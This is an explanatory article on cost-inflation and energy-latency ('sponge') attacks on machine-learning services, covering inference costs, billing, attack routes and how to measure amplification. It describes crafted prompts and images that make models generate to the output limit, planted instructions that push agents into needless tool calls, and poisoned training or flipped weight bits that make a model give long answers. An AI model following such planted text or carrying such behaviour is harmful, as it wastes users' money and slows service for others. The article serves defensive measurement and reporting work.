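# Energy-latency and cost-inflation attacks on machine-learning services

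## How a request to a model turns into time, energy and money

A cost-inflation attack makes a machine-learning model use more computation, time, energy or money than it normally would, often while its answers stay correct. The target can be a chatbot in a data centre, a translation service, a battery-powered sensor or the camera software of a car. The harm can be a slow answer, a large bill, a flat battery or a missed deadline. Researchers also call these energy-latency, slowdown, inference-cost or sponge attacks. The name "sponge" comes from *Sponge Examples* (2020) by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, who built inputs that soak up as much energy or time as possible.

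These attacks work because nobody fixes the cost of a model's answer in advance. A single request to a hosted language model shows why.

### One request, step by step

When a customer types a question into a chatbot, the service first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary. A common word usually makes one token and a rare one makes several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", whose sixteen letters make four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it makes seven, and a string of letters and slashes of the same length makes sixteen. This step alone can therefore make the amount of work vary fourfold for the same number of characters.

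The model then processes the prompt. It already has every prompt token, so the GPU can work on all of them at once. This phase, called prefill, ends with a probability for each token that could begin the answer, and the service picks one. The model then generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. Each step computes the probabilities of the next token from all the tokens before it, so it can't start until the service has picked the previous token. Each step also needs a pass through the model that does little arithmetic but reads a lot of data from memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of a single request's waiting time to decoding.

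Generation stops when the service selects a special end token. This token is in the dictionary, and the model gives it a probability at every step, as it does every other token. If the service never selects it, generation stops at the output limit, a configured maximum number of tokens for one request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists separate codes for an answer that finished naturally, one that hit the customer's limit and one that filled the model's context window (the total text it can handle at once). Operators can use these codes to count how many answers reach a limit.

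OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens for that model. Customers can set a lower limit for each request, which OpenAI recommends to control cost and delay. Some models also generate reasoning tokens while they work towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, these tokens take up context and customers are billed for them, although they never see them.

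Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' attention keys and values at every step, the server stores them in memory, in the KV cache. Kwon and colleagues calculate that each token adds 800 kilobytes to the cache for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, so a request of 2,048 tokens takes about 1.6 gigabytes. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the model's weights fill about 65% and the cache gets close to 30%, which is enough for roughly seven full-length requests.

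Servers also batch requests, running many through the model together. Each pass reads the model's weights from memory, and all the requests in a batch share that read. Modern servers rebuild the batch after every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. An unfinished request keeps its place and its cache keeps growing, so one customer's very long answer can delay other customers' requests.

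### From tokens to joules and dollars

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a batch into two parts:

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

N is the number of output tokens in each request. E_fixed covers the prompt and the one-time set-up, and E_step is the energy that one more step of generation adds for the whole batch. They measured Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on an Nvidia H200 GPU with sixteen requests in the batch and a context of about 4,000 tokens each. The batch used 1.19 kilojoules when each answer was 10 tokens long and 5.93 kilojoules at 512 tokens. A straight line through those two readings gives about 1.1 kilojoules of fixed energy and 9.4 joules per step, so generation overtakes the fixed part at a little under 120 output tokens. (The line is an approximation. In very long answers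 the steps themselves get dearer, because the cache that each one reads keeps growing.)

Over the same range, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules because longer answers spread the fixed part of the energy over more tokens. An operator who tracks only joules per token would see a tenfold efficiency gain even though the energy bill rose fivefold.

Researchers differ on how much the prompt contributes to energy use. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that its share is negligible, but that comparison used inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, and every answer had 256. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also finds that decoding uses most of the energy, except in tasks with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of input and a limit of ten tokens of output. It also reports that a longer input raised DeepSeek-6.7B's average energy per token from 5.22 to 8.59 joules, with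 outputs of similar length. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that prompt processing deserves more attention as systems take in longer contexts. These results are reasonably consistent if the ratio of input to output determines which stage uses more energy. Long answers would then be the main concern for a chatbot that receives short questions, while a service that reads whole contracts and returns one word would use most of its energy processing the prompt.

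The price of a request tracks its token count more closely than its energy use does. Providers usually charge one rate for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an output rate five times the input rate for every model. In its example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5, 50,000 input tokens cost $0.20, 15,000 output tokens cost $0.30 and the session time adds $0.08. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a 500-token answer costs $0.025 and one that runs to the output limit costs $6.40.

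A per-token price is only a rough guide to the time and energy a request uses. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000 on most of its recent models, although the hardware does quite different work for the two. As Vellaisamy and colleagues point out, customers pay by the token, while the GPU draws power for as long as the request occupies it. An attack can therefore increase delay or energy use without changing the customer's bill.

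### Why two inputs of the same size can cost different amounts

Requests to a language model vary in the time, energy and money they use, most obviously because answers vary in length. A twenty-token question may call for "yes" or for an essay. Some models and chips also do less work on easy inputs, which creates a gap between the resources a request usually uses and the most it could use.

Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which add nothing to the result, and the memory traffic that goes with them. Many networks produce these zeros by passing the result of each artificial neuron through a function, ReLU, that replaces every negative number with zero. The share of zeros is called the activation sparsity, and an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy on such a chip. It may use no extra energy on an ordinary GPU, because standard GPU software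 generally does not skip scattered zeros, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. Whether the weakness exists therefore depends on the hardware as much as on the model.

A network with early exits can save work by giving its answer at one of several depths. At each exit, the system checks its confidence in the provisional answer and stops if that confidence passes a threshold. A clear photograph of a cat may need only a few layers, while a blurred one goes through them all. Early exits reduce the average amount of computation but not the maximum. To force the maximum, an attacker needs an input that keeps the confidence below the threshold at every check.

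Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of today's large language models, contain many subnetworks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, set out the mechanism in two formulas. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters a layer. The router, a small component with its own weights W, computes one score per expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

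G(h) = softmax(h · W)

The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score:

y = Σ G(h)ᵢ · eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

Here eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and y is the output of the layer. Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128.

Since k is fixed, every token needs about the same amount of arithmetic. The time varies because providers spread the experts over several GPUs, and a layer is not finished until the busiest GPU is. If Mixtral's eight experts are placed two to a GPU and an input sends every token to the two experts on one GPU, that GPU does four times the work it would do under an even split, while the other three sit idle. The number of tokens billed stays the same.

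### Where these attacks belong

Security engineers commonly sort attacks by whether they damage secrecy, correctness or availability (whether a system responds when people need it). Making an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign damages correctness. Extracting training data damages secrecy, and so does inferring something private from how long a model takes to reply, even though that attack depends on variable running times, as cost-inflation attacks do. Cost-inflation attacks damage availability. A monitor that tracks only accuracy will miss those that leave the answer unchanged. Some do change the output, and Gu and colleagues point to repetition and truncation as visible signs. They also recommend that monitors include timing.

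Flooding a network also damages availability, by sending more traffic than the connection or the server can handle. The usual defenses are rate limits, filters and spare capacity. A cost-inflation attack can consist of a single request of ordinary size that causes the model to do far more computation than usual, so a filter that counts requests or measures their length may let it through. An attacker can also combine the two methods. A rate limit still reduces the total damage, but it does not cap the damage per request.

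An older kind of attack slows ordinary software in a similar way. A hash table spreads its entries over many slots so that finding one takes about one step. If an attacker picks keys that all fall into the same slot, the program must search a growing list for each insertion, and inserting n entries can take about n²/2 steps instead of about n. Some programs that search text for patterns have a similar flaw, and a short string can make them run for a very long time. Gu and colleagues regard these attacks as the ones most closely related to attacks on neural networks.

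The parallel with hash tables has limits that matter for defence. A programmer can often work out the worst case of a hash table by reading the code. For neural networks, researchers mostly search for inputs that require a lot of computation and report the worst they found, without proving that nothing worse exists. Failing to find such an input is therefore weak evidence of safety, whereas a hard limit on the work holds whether or not anybody has found the worst input. The number of steps in the hash table also rises with the square of the number of entries, while the computation needed to generate text rises roughly in proportion to its length, so the attacker's gain there comes from the number of extra tokens.

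### What is expensive, and how the attacker reaches it

Two questions about an attack are easily confused: which stage of handling a request uses the extra time, energy or money, and how the attacker triggers it. The stage may be decoding, expert routing or a queue that many users share. The delivery route may be a prompt, a retrieved document, training data or altered weights. Gu and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction because several routes can lead to the same stage, as with longer output.

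| Delivery route | What the attacker must control | Where the longer output appears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of a request | In the answer to that request |
| Document | A page or file that the service retrieves | In other people's requests that bring in the document |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples used to train the model | In the trained model's answers, sometimes only when a trigger is present |
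| Bit flip (one stored bit of a weight changes from 0 to 1 or back) | The memory that holds the model's weights | Potentially in any answer from that copy of the model |

The expensive stage is the same in all four rows, and an output limit caps the damage in each. The rows differ in who can carry out the attack, how long it lasts and what a repair involves. Blocking an abusive account deals with a hostile prompt but does nothing for a model that learned the behaviour in training, because no customer is to blame and every copy of the weights has the fault. An operator who knows only that answers have become longer can identify the stage but still has to find out how the attack was carried out.

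Defenders need to keep time and cost bounded while someone is trying to drive them up. They first work out who pays for the extra computation and measure how much an attack adds. They then test attacks that use crafted inputs, outside text, shared servers, poisoned training and altered weights. Finally, they set limits that hold during an attack, tell its possible causes apart and restore normal service.

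## Working out who pays for the extra computation

The person who makes a model do extra work often isn't the one who pays for it. An inflated request can add to a bill for tokens, GPU hours or electricity, take up server capacity that could have handled other requests, and make other users wait. A service's pricing determines who gets the bill, but does much less to protect other users from delays.

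| Arrangement | Who pays the extra bill | Who loses server capacity | Who waits | Does the sender of a crafted prompt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token billing | The customer whose account sent the request | The provider, though the token price makes up for some or all of it | The provider's other customers | Yes, if the attack adds tokens |
| Flat subscription | The provider, up to the plan's usage limit | The provider | Other subscribers | Nothing beyond the fee, but the attack uses up the sender's allowance |
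| Free tier | The provider | The provider | Other free users, and paying ones on the same servers | No |
| Application that pays for its visitors' requests | The application's operator | The model provider, which the operator pays by the token | The application's other visitors, and the provider's other customers | No |
| Self-hosting | The operator, in electricity, GPU hours or extra machines | The operator | Everyone else who uses the service | Only if the operator charges by use |

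An operator can sometimes accept a higher bill to avoid slower service, or the reverse. *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists autoscaling among the ways such an attack does damage. Autoscaling software adds machines when the load rises, which increases the operator's bill. If the operator has a fixed set of GPUs, the bill stays roughly the same but users wait longer, so a team that checks only the bill could miss the attack.

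### The self-targeting argument

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *BitHydra* that crafted prompts are a weaker threat than they look because they are self-targeting, meaning the extra cost falls on the attacker's own requests. Under per-token billing, the account that sent the prompt pays for the long answer, and the provider suffers only "mild externalities". To hurt anyone else at scale, the attacker must keep sending prompts, which costs more and is easier to detect. Each prompt also affects only its own answer, so the damage ends when the attacker stops.

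The argument prepares the ground for their own attack, which alters the model's weights instead, so it deserves a check against each billing arrangement.

Under per-token billing, the attacker pays for much of the extra computation. At $20 per million output tokens, the rate implied by Anthropic's example for Claude Opus 5.5, an attacker who gets an 8,000-token answer pays $0.16, compared with $0.008 for an ordinary 400-token answer. A hundred thousand of the longer answers cost the attacker $16,000, and the provider doesn't lose money on them if the price covers its costs.

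Charging per token still leaves two gaps. Some attacks, such as overloading a few of a model's experts, add no tokens, so the attacker pays the ordinary price for a request that costs the provider more to serve. The charge also compensates only the provider, not other customers whose answers arrive late. Gu and colleagues point out that requests share the scheduler and the memory for the KV cache, so an attack also slows other tenants' requests. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a crafted input affects only its own answer.

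A flat subscription weakens the argument, because the attacker pays the same fee however long the answers are and the provider pays for the extra computation. The argument still partly holds, because the usage limit caps the loss from each account and an attacker who wants to do more damage must pay for more accounts. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance on crafted prompts may cost the provider no more than a customer who uses it all on real work.

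The argument fails on a free tier because the sender has no bill. The attacker still has to put effort into opening accounts and staying under whatever limits the provider sets.

It also fails when an application pays for its visitors' requests. Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website. The shop pays the model provider, and anyone who opens the page can use the chatbot. At $20 per million output tokens, a hostile visitor can add $800 to the shop's bill with 100,000 ordinary answers of 400 tokens, or with only 5,000 answers of 8,000 tokens. If the shop uses GPT-6 Astra and leaves the output limit at its maximum, 125 answers that reach the limit, at $6.40 each, are enough. To the model provider, the attack looks like a paying customer whose answers have become long.

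A company that hosts its own model pays for the electricity and machines and has no per-token bill to pass on. A member of the public who sends a crafted prompt pays nothing unless the company charges by use.

The argument can fail under per-token billing too, when the attacker and the sender are different people. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers planted instructions or poisoned tool data that push an agent, a model that can call other software, into needless searches and tool calls. The user whose agent read the planted text pays for them. Someone who sends crafted prompts with a stolen API key (the secret code that identifies a paying account) also leaves the account's owner with the bill.

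An attacker who crafts a prompt pays for the extra computation only if they also send the prompt, they are billed per token for the answer, and the extra computation produces extra tokens. Many ordinary deployments don't meet all three conditions. Even when they do, an attacker who wants to delay a competitor's customers might be willing to pay.

Yan and colleagues also say that attacks with crafted inputs need enough traffic to be easily noticed, while MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* notes that a few queries that each take a lot of computation may be harder to detect than a flood of ordinary ones. Both can be right, because crafted prompts need less traffic than a flood but more than a change to the model's weights, which needs no hostile traffic once it is in place.

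### How altered weights change the bill

An attacker who alters the weights of a deployed model can make it give every user long answers. Yan and colleagues report that after they flipped a single bit in Llama-3-8B, its answers to all their test prompts ran to the output limit. The attacker's spending doesn't rise with the number of long answers, because other people send the requests.

The effect on the total depends on how many requests the attack reaches. Suppose a service handles N requests that normally cost c each, and an attack makes a share p of them cost A times as much (A is the amplification factor). The unaffected requests cost (1 − p)Nc and the affected ones cost pNAc. Dividing their sum by the normal bill, Nc, gives the growth of the bill:

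(1 − p) + pA = 1 + p(A − 1)

Suppose the service returns 100,000 answers a month, normally of 400 tokens each, and the attack lengthens each affected answer to 8,000 tokens, so A is 20. The bills below cover only output tokens. The $50 figure is OpenAI's current list price for GPT-6 Astra.

| Share of requests affected | Growth of the bill | Bill at $20 per million tokens | Bill at $50 per million tokens |
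|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1.19 | $952 | $2,380 |
| 10% | 2.9 | $2,320 | $5,800 |
| 100% | 20 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

An attack with a twentyfold amplification factor raises the bill by 19% if it reaches one request in a hundred, an increase an operator could mistake for a busy month. The bill doubles once the attack reaches a little over 5% of requests. A modest amplification factor in altered weights can therefore do more harm than a much larger one in a rare prompt. If altered weights triple the length of every answer, the bill triples, which is a larger increase than in the 10% row of the table.

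The same formula gives a rough estimate of when a service will run out of capacity. If the service normally uses 60% of its capacity and its work grows in proportion to its output tokens, it can handle 1.67 times its usual load. With A at 20, it reaches that limit when the attack affects about 3.5% of requests, so a queue can build up well before the bill doubles.

The estimate can be wrong if either of the formula's two assumptions fails. The first is that the affected requests normally cost about as much as the others. If they don't, p should be their share of the normal bill, so it should be 10% for an attack on the 1% of requests that normally make up 10% of the bill. The second is that people would have sent the affected requests anyway. If an attacker adds new requests to the normal traffic, their whole cost is extra. A thousand added answers of 8,000 tokens bring the $800 bill to $960,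 slightly more than the $952 in the table.

An output limit caps A. If the service stops every answer at 1,000 tokens, A can't exceed 2.5 for a normal answer of 400 tokens, and the highest possible bill at $20 per million tokens is $2,000. The limit also cuts off legitimate answers longer than 1,000 tokens.

### Who loses when someone tampers with a hosted model

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, consider a provider that hosts an open mixture-of-experts model and charges its users for input and output tokens. The attacker flips bits in the part of the model that chooses the experts, which makes the answers longer. They call this a denial-of-wallet attack, which aims to run up the victim's bill whether or not the service stops. In their case, the users pay the larger bill. If answers grow from 400 tokens to 8,000, the users together pay $16,000 instead of $800.

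The provider sells more tokens at first, and its revenue may rise while it has idle GPUs. Once the GPUs are full, they produce roughly as many tokens an hour as before, so revenue stays about level while customers get one-twentieth as many answers. Customers who aren't served wait or go elsewhere. Yan and colleagues expect the provider to face higher operating costs and congestion, then damage to its reputation and a loss of users. It would probably also face demands for refunds. These effects may not appear in its sales figures for the first few days, so a provider that watches only revenue could mistake the attack for growing demand.

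When customers pay by subscription, the provider bears the loss immediately because it does the extra work for the same fees. Whoever runs a free application built on a tampered model pays for every longer answer, even though neither they nor their visitors did anything unusual. A company that hosts its own model pays for the extra computation and also loses capacity.

These attacks cost the attacker little per victim, but they are not free to mount. Both papers assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and rents space on the same physical server as the victim. A provider can close this route by keeping its models on machines where no outsider can run code. An attacker who poisons training data so that a model learns to give long answers doesn't need the shared server, and the economics are similar because users again send the requests.

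### How official catalogues classify the threat

A security team that reports an inflated bill may have to file it under a standard category, and these categories differ in what they cover.

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, defines "unbounded consumption" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* as an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inference, which is the work of producing outputs from a trained model. The entry covers denial of wallet, resource-intensive queries, floods of requests, and attempts to copy a model through its public interface. The last two need not involve inflated answers.

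OWASP (2026) published the current edition of the list in August and moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti, the entry now centres on the gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. Invicti quotes the new text as saying that attackers can trigger expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves", which is close to the opposite of the self-targeting argument. The same sentence of the entry mentions crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows, and someone other than the attacker usually pays in the last two cases. Citadelo, another security firm, adds in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that reasoning models and agents widen the gap because one request can set off many further operations.

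OWASP's 2025 entry describes denial of wallet as a financial burden on the service provider, while Lin and colleagues use the term for a higher bill for the service's users. A report that uses the term should therefore say whose bill went up.

The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* (2026), MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Cost Harvesting under Impact, the heading for techniques that disrupt availability or damage integrity. Cost Harvesting has three variants. Resource-Intensive Queries covers crafted inputs, including sponge examples. Agentic Resource Consumption covers needless tool calls. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of normal or simple requests, which exploit automatic scaling and pay-per-use billing.

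All three variants depend on what goes into the model, and the OWASP definition is also about what users can make an application do. Altered weights fit neither entry very well, because the users of a tampered model ask ordinary questions. A team that uses either entry as a checklist should add changes to the weights.

Like security engineers, NIST, the US standards agency, uses the categories of secrecy, correctness and availability, and Gu and colleagues follow it in placing these attacks under availability. That category also covers altered weights, so it doesn't distinguish a hostile customer from a damaged model. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix matching each of its ten risks to MITRE and NIST documents, which should help teams that have to report under more than one scheme.

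### Telling real attacks from other large bills

A bill for output tokens is the number of requests multiplied by the average answer length and the price per token. A crafted input or an altered weight raises the average length. Other common causes of an unexpectedly high bill mostly raise the number of requests.

A thief who runs ordinary work on a stolen API key sends many extra requests, though the answers may be of normal length. MITRE calls this resource hijacking when the thief wants the computation for another purpose, and reserves Cost Harvesting for attackers who want to cause the victim a financial loss. OWASP lists stolen credentials under unbounded consumption, so a theft can fall under OWASP's category but not under Cost Harvesting. OWASP's 2025 entry also cites an incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulated API limits and a denial of service. Changing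 a limit lets more requests through, which differs from sending an input that makes one request take much more computation.

An agent can run up a bill by accident, without any attacker. It may retry a failing tool all night, or two agents may keep answering each other. Each call can look normal while the total grows by the hour. On the invoice, such a loop can look the same as an agent following planted instructions, so telling them apart requires checking the text the agent read before it began.

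This makes general incident counts a poor measure of how often cost-inflation attacks happen. OWASP's 2026 ranking draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, but according to Invicti, this data has only a quarter of the weight and a practitioner vote has the rest. The category also groups crafted prompts with floods and stolen keys. Its rise to sixth place reflects the combined vote and incident data for the whole category, so it is weak evidence about whether sponge examples or bit flips in particular have become more serious.

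ATLAS labels its techniques by maturity, using grades that include "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized". insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, an unofficial copy of the entry, grades the technique "Feasible", which it explains as possible in theory but not publicly demonstrated. The copy is older than the July edition and the explanation may be the site's own, so this is weak evidence. The evidence on weight tampering in the two bit-flip papers comes from experiments. Lin and colleagues, for example, ran open models on three Nvidia A100 GPUs and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. Such a test can measure how much longer a changed model's answers become, but not how often anyone attacks a commercial service this way.

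A large invoice alone does not confirm an attack. An investigator would need to show that answers grew longer or slower for comparable requests, trace the change to a particular text or an altered model weight, and find some sign that a person intended it. This requires records that a provider's monthly total does not include: which API key sent each request, how many tokens went in and out, why generation stopped, and what outside text the model had read.

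## Measuring how much an attack adds

To show that an attack has made requests more expensive, an investigator needs a fair estimate of what they would normally cost. The usual measure is the amplification factor, the A in the formula for the growth of a bill. Gu and colleagues define it for an attacked request x and any cost M, such as seconds, joules or output tokens:

A = M(x) / median of M over matched benign requests

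The benign requests should match the attacked one in model, task, settings, hardware and load, because each of these also affects the time or energy a request takes. If a tester times the attack on a busy server and the ordinary requests on an idle one, part of the measured increase comes from queueing. When the attacker modifies an ordinary input, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph, the best comparison is the original input under the same conditions.

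Using the median keeps a few very long answers from shifting the baseline, but a bill depends on the mean. If ordinary answers have a median of 400 tokens and a mean of 800, an 8,000-token answer has an amplification factor of 20 relative to the median but costs only ten times as much as the average answer. The mean is therefore the better baseline for predicting a bill.

### Choosing a fair baseline

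The tester must choose the benign requests without looking at the quantity that the attack changes. Suppose a crafted question produces 8,000 tokens, and the tester compares it with benign requests that also produced about 8,000. The factor comes out near 1, so the attack appears to add almost nothing. Choosing benign requests with unusually short answers makes the attack look larger than it is. The tester can guard against both errors by fixing the selection rule beforehand, for example "all questions of this type from last week's log".

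Timing one crafted input fifty times shows how much the timing varies, but it tests only that input. To learn how the attack behaves in general, the tester needs many different attacked inputs, each with its own benign match. If the benign measurement is zero, as when an object detector finds nothing on an empty road, the ratio is undefined and the report should give the absolute increase. A ratio of answer length to prompt length, such as the 286.7 reported for the attack ReasoningBomb, isn't an amplification factor because it doesn't compare the attack with a benign request.

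### The output limit often sets the headline number

If an attack keeps a language model generating until the output limit, the factor for output tokens is that limit divided by the normal answer length. With normal answers of 400 tokens, the factor is about 5 at a limit of 2,048 tokens and 20 at a limit of 8,000. If normal answers are only 100 tokens long, the same attack gives factors of about 20 and 80 at those limits.

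Published attacks get this close to the limit. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) reports that its crafted prompts made base models, which are not fine-tuned for chat, run to the maximum length roughly 90–100% of the time. *Hidden Tail* (2025), which uses altered images to lengthen a model's answers, reports that the average length was significantly higher with a limit of 4,096 tokens than with one of 2,048. Two papers that use different limits can therefore report very different factors for equally strong attacks.

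A test should use the service's actual token limit and report the number of tokens as well as the ratio. It should also record how many answers reach the limit with and without the attack, since some hard questions produce answers that long anyway. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) includes this control, comparing how often the tampered and original models ran out of tokens when the limit was raised to 20,000.

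### From one slow stage to a slow system

An attack usually inflates one stage of a system, and the other stages dilute the effect. Suppose a system normally takes time T and one stage accounts for a share f of it. That stage takes fT and the rest takes (1 − f)T. If an attack makes the stage A times slower and changes nothing else, the new total is

(1 − f)T + AfT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

so the end-to-end factor is 1 + f(A − 1). This has the same form as the formula for the bill, with a share of time in place of a share of requests. It assumes that the stages run one after another. If they overlap, the dilution is greater.

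*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the camera software of self-driving cars. A detector draws boxes around the objects in each video frame, and a tracker compares these boxes with a list of objects it is already tracking, so the tracker's work grows with the number of boxes multiplied by the length of the list. The tracker keeps an object on the list for a number of frames after the detector stops reporting it, in case a passing lorry has hidden it. SlowTrack adds faint noise to the video so that the detector reports phantom objects, then makes them reappear just before the tracker would delete them. The list keeps growing even if the detector can report only a fixed number of boxes per frame.

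Ma and colleagues report an average slowdown of 453.8 times for the tracking stage and 28.4 times for the whole pipeline. They define both figures as the added time divided by the normal time, which is A − 1, so the implied share is 28.4 / 453.8, or about 6%. (Reading the figures as plain ratios gives nearly the same answer.)

Both averages come from 24 combinations of tracker, dataset and GPU, and neither describes a typical case well. Three of the combinations, all using the tracker FairMOT on one dataset, contribute about 60% of the tracking total. The median slowdown is about 236. The implied share of normal time ranges from 1.6% to 44%, so an engineer should measure it on the actual system instead of using the 6% figure.

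The formula also shows when an attack causes a missed deadline. If the system must answer within time D, it misses when 1 + f(A − 1) is greater than D/T, that is, when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Ma and colleagues tested the tracker SORT on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, among other combinations. Their figures imply a normal processing time of about 21 milliseconds, of which tracking takes 23%. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an attack must slow tracking by a factor of about 18 to cause a miss. SlowTrack slowed it by a factor of about 226, and two earlier attacks on object detectors, Phantom Sponges and Overload, slowed it by about 34 and 84. All three would cause a miss. If tracking took only 6% of the same 21 milliseconds, the threshold would be about 64, and Phantom Sponges would no longer cause a miss.

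How late an answer is matters even after the deadline has passed. The whole pipeline took 199 milliseconds under Phantom Sponges, 411 under Overload and 1,082 under SlowTrack. When Ma and colleagues fed delays modelled on SORT's timings into a driving simulator, the car crashed in 3, 7 and 19 of 20 runs respectively, and never without an attack. The three attacks could still have had the same number of missed deadlines. Gu and colleagues recommend recording how late the answers are, how many deadlines the system misses in a row and how long it takes to recover. They prefer to report missed deadlines as the absolute rise in the miss rate, because a well-built system normally misses almost none and a ratio would mean dividing by nearly zero.

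The factors also vary with the hardware. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran SlowTrack against the tracker ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, about 43 times, while Ma and colleagues had reported increases of 169 to 204 times for ByteTrack on desktop GPUs with the same dataset. The smaller increase was still enough to break the system, because the slowest 1% of frames on the Jetson took at least 190.9 milliseconds and the usual limit is 33 to 100.

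### Why counts don't turn directly into seconds

Testers often count tokens, arithmetic operations or candidate boxes because these counts are easier to reproduce on another machine than timings, but a count can rise much faster than the time. Gu and colleagues cite Groundswell, an attack that increased the number of candidate boxes in an object detector 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, while the total time increased 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Part of the gap arises because the total time includes other stages that the attack doesn't slow as much. Processors also do many operations in parallel, and they may spend much of their time moving data or starting small jobs, and that time doesn't grow in proportion to the arithmetic.

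Energy also needs its own measurement because it doesn't rise in proportion to the token count, as the batch that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured showed. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered an image and its prompt together to get longer answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, time rose about 4.6 times and estimated energy 5.3 times. On BLIP-2, time rose 36.6 times and estimated energy 32.7 times. Average power therefore rose by about 15% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell by about 11% on BLIP-2, so a tester can't reliably infer energy from time.

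*DRAINCODE* (2026), a study of attacks on code-writing models, measured energy through Nvidia's GPU monitoring interface and notes that these readings leave out the CPU and the rest of the machine. An operator who pays for the whole server's electricity needs a reading at the plug or the rack.

*TrackFlood* (2026), another attack on object trackers, offers a timing protocol that others can copy. It fixes the processor's clock speed, discards 20 warm-up runs and reports medians. It also times the detector on the GPU and the tracker on the CPU separately, so readers can calculate each one's share.

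### What to record on a shared service

On a server with many users, the operator needs to know how an attack affects everyone else, so the attacker's own request may be the least useful one to time. The test should run the same ordinary workload twice, once alone and once alongside the attack.

This comparison needs higher percentiles of latency as well as the median. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile. If an attack makes 3% of ordinary requests wait an extra minute, the first two barely change, while the 99th percentile rises by about a minute. Latency can also look better than it is if the server refuses or cuts off slow requests, because the worst cases drop out of the figures. Counting refusals, truncated answers and goodput (the number of useful requests completed per second) addresses this problem.

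*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which attacks AI agents through the tools they call, uses this kind of design. The researchers ran a fixed benign workload beside the attack and recorded the workload's speed in tokens per second, along with total energy and peak KV cache use. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also solved the user's task, which separates hidden resource use from obvious failure.

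The report must also describe the workload: when requests arrive, the mix of request types, how many run at once, how the server batches and schedules them, and how long the test lasts. Near full capacity, a small rise in demand can make the queue much longer, so a result at 50% load is a poor guide to the result at 95%. Requests in the same run also affect each other through the queue, so ten thousand of them are closer to one observation than to ten thousand independent ones, and the tester should repeat the whole run.

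### The attacker's side of the ledger

A large factor is less worrying if each success is expensive for the attacker, who pays once to prepare the attack and again for each attempt, including failures. Gu and colleagues report that one Engorgio prompt for LLaMA-7B took about 165 seconds to prepare on an H100 GPU and could then be reused. They also cite an attack on a network for event cameras that needs about four minutes of GPU time for each input, which is too slow for a live stream.

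Suppose an attacker spends $100 on preparation and then one cent per attempt, mostly for new accounts, to attack a shop's free chatbot. Half of the attempts produce an 8,000-token answer, which costs the shop $0.16 at $20 per million output tokens. The other half produce ordinary answers, which cost $0.008 each. All of this cost is extra, because the attacker added the requests.

| Attempts | Attacker spends | Shop loses | Loss per attacker dollar |
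|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $101 | $8.40 | $0.08 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $840 | $4.20 |

The amplification factor of a successful attempt is 20 in both rows. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how often the attacker can reuse the preparation, so limiting attempts per visitor may help more than one would expect from the factor alone. The attacker's expense matters less when safety is at stake, since someone who wants to delay one car's braking may not care about it.

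Published factors can also leave out failed attempts. *SkillBloat* (2026), which attacks coding agents through the add-on skills they load, reports average factors from 5.4 to 10.1, with peaks of about 72 and 76 on single tasks. These averages include only the best attack found for each pair of skill and task, so they are a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker can achieve but overstate what an average attempt adds.

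### A template for a test report

A reviewer should be able to recalculate every factor in a report from the raw log. The template below asks for what that requires.

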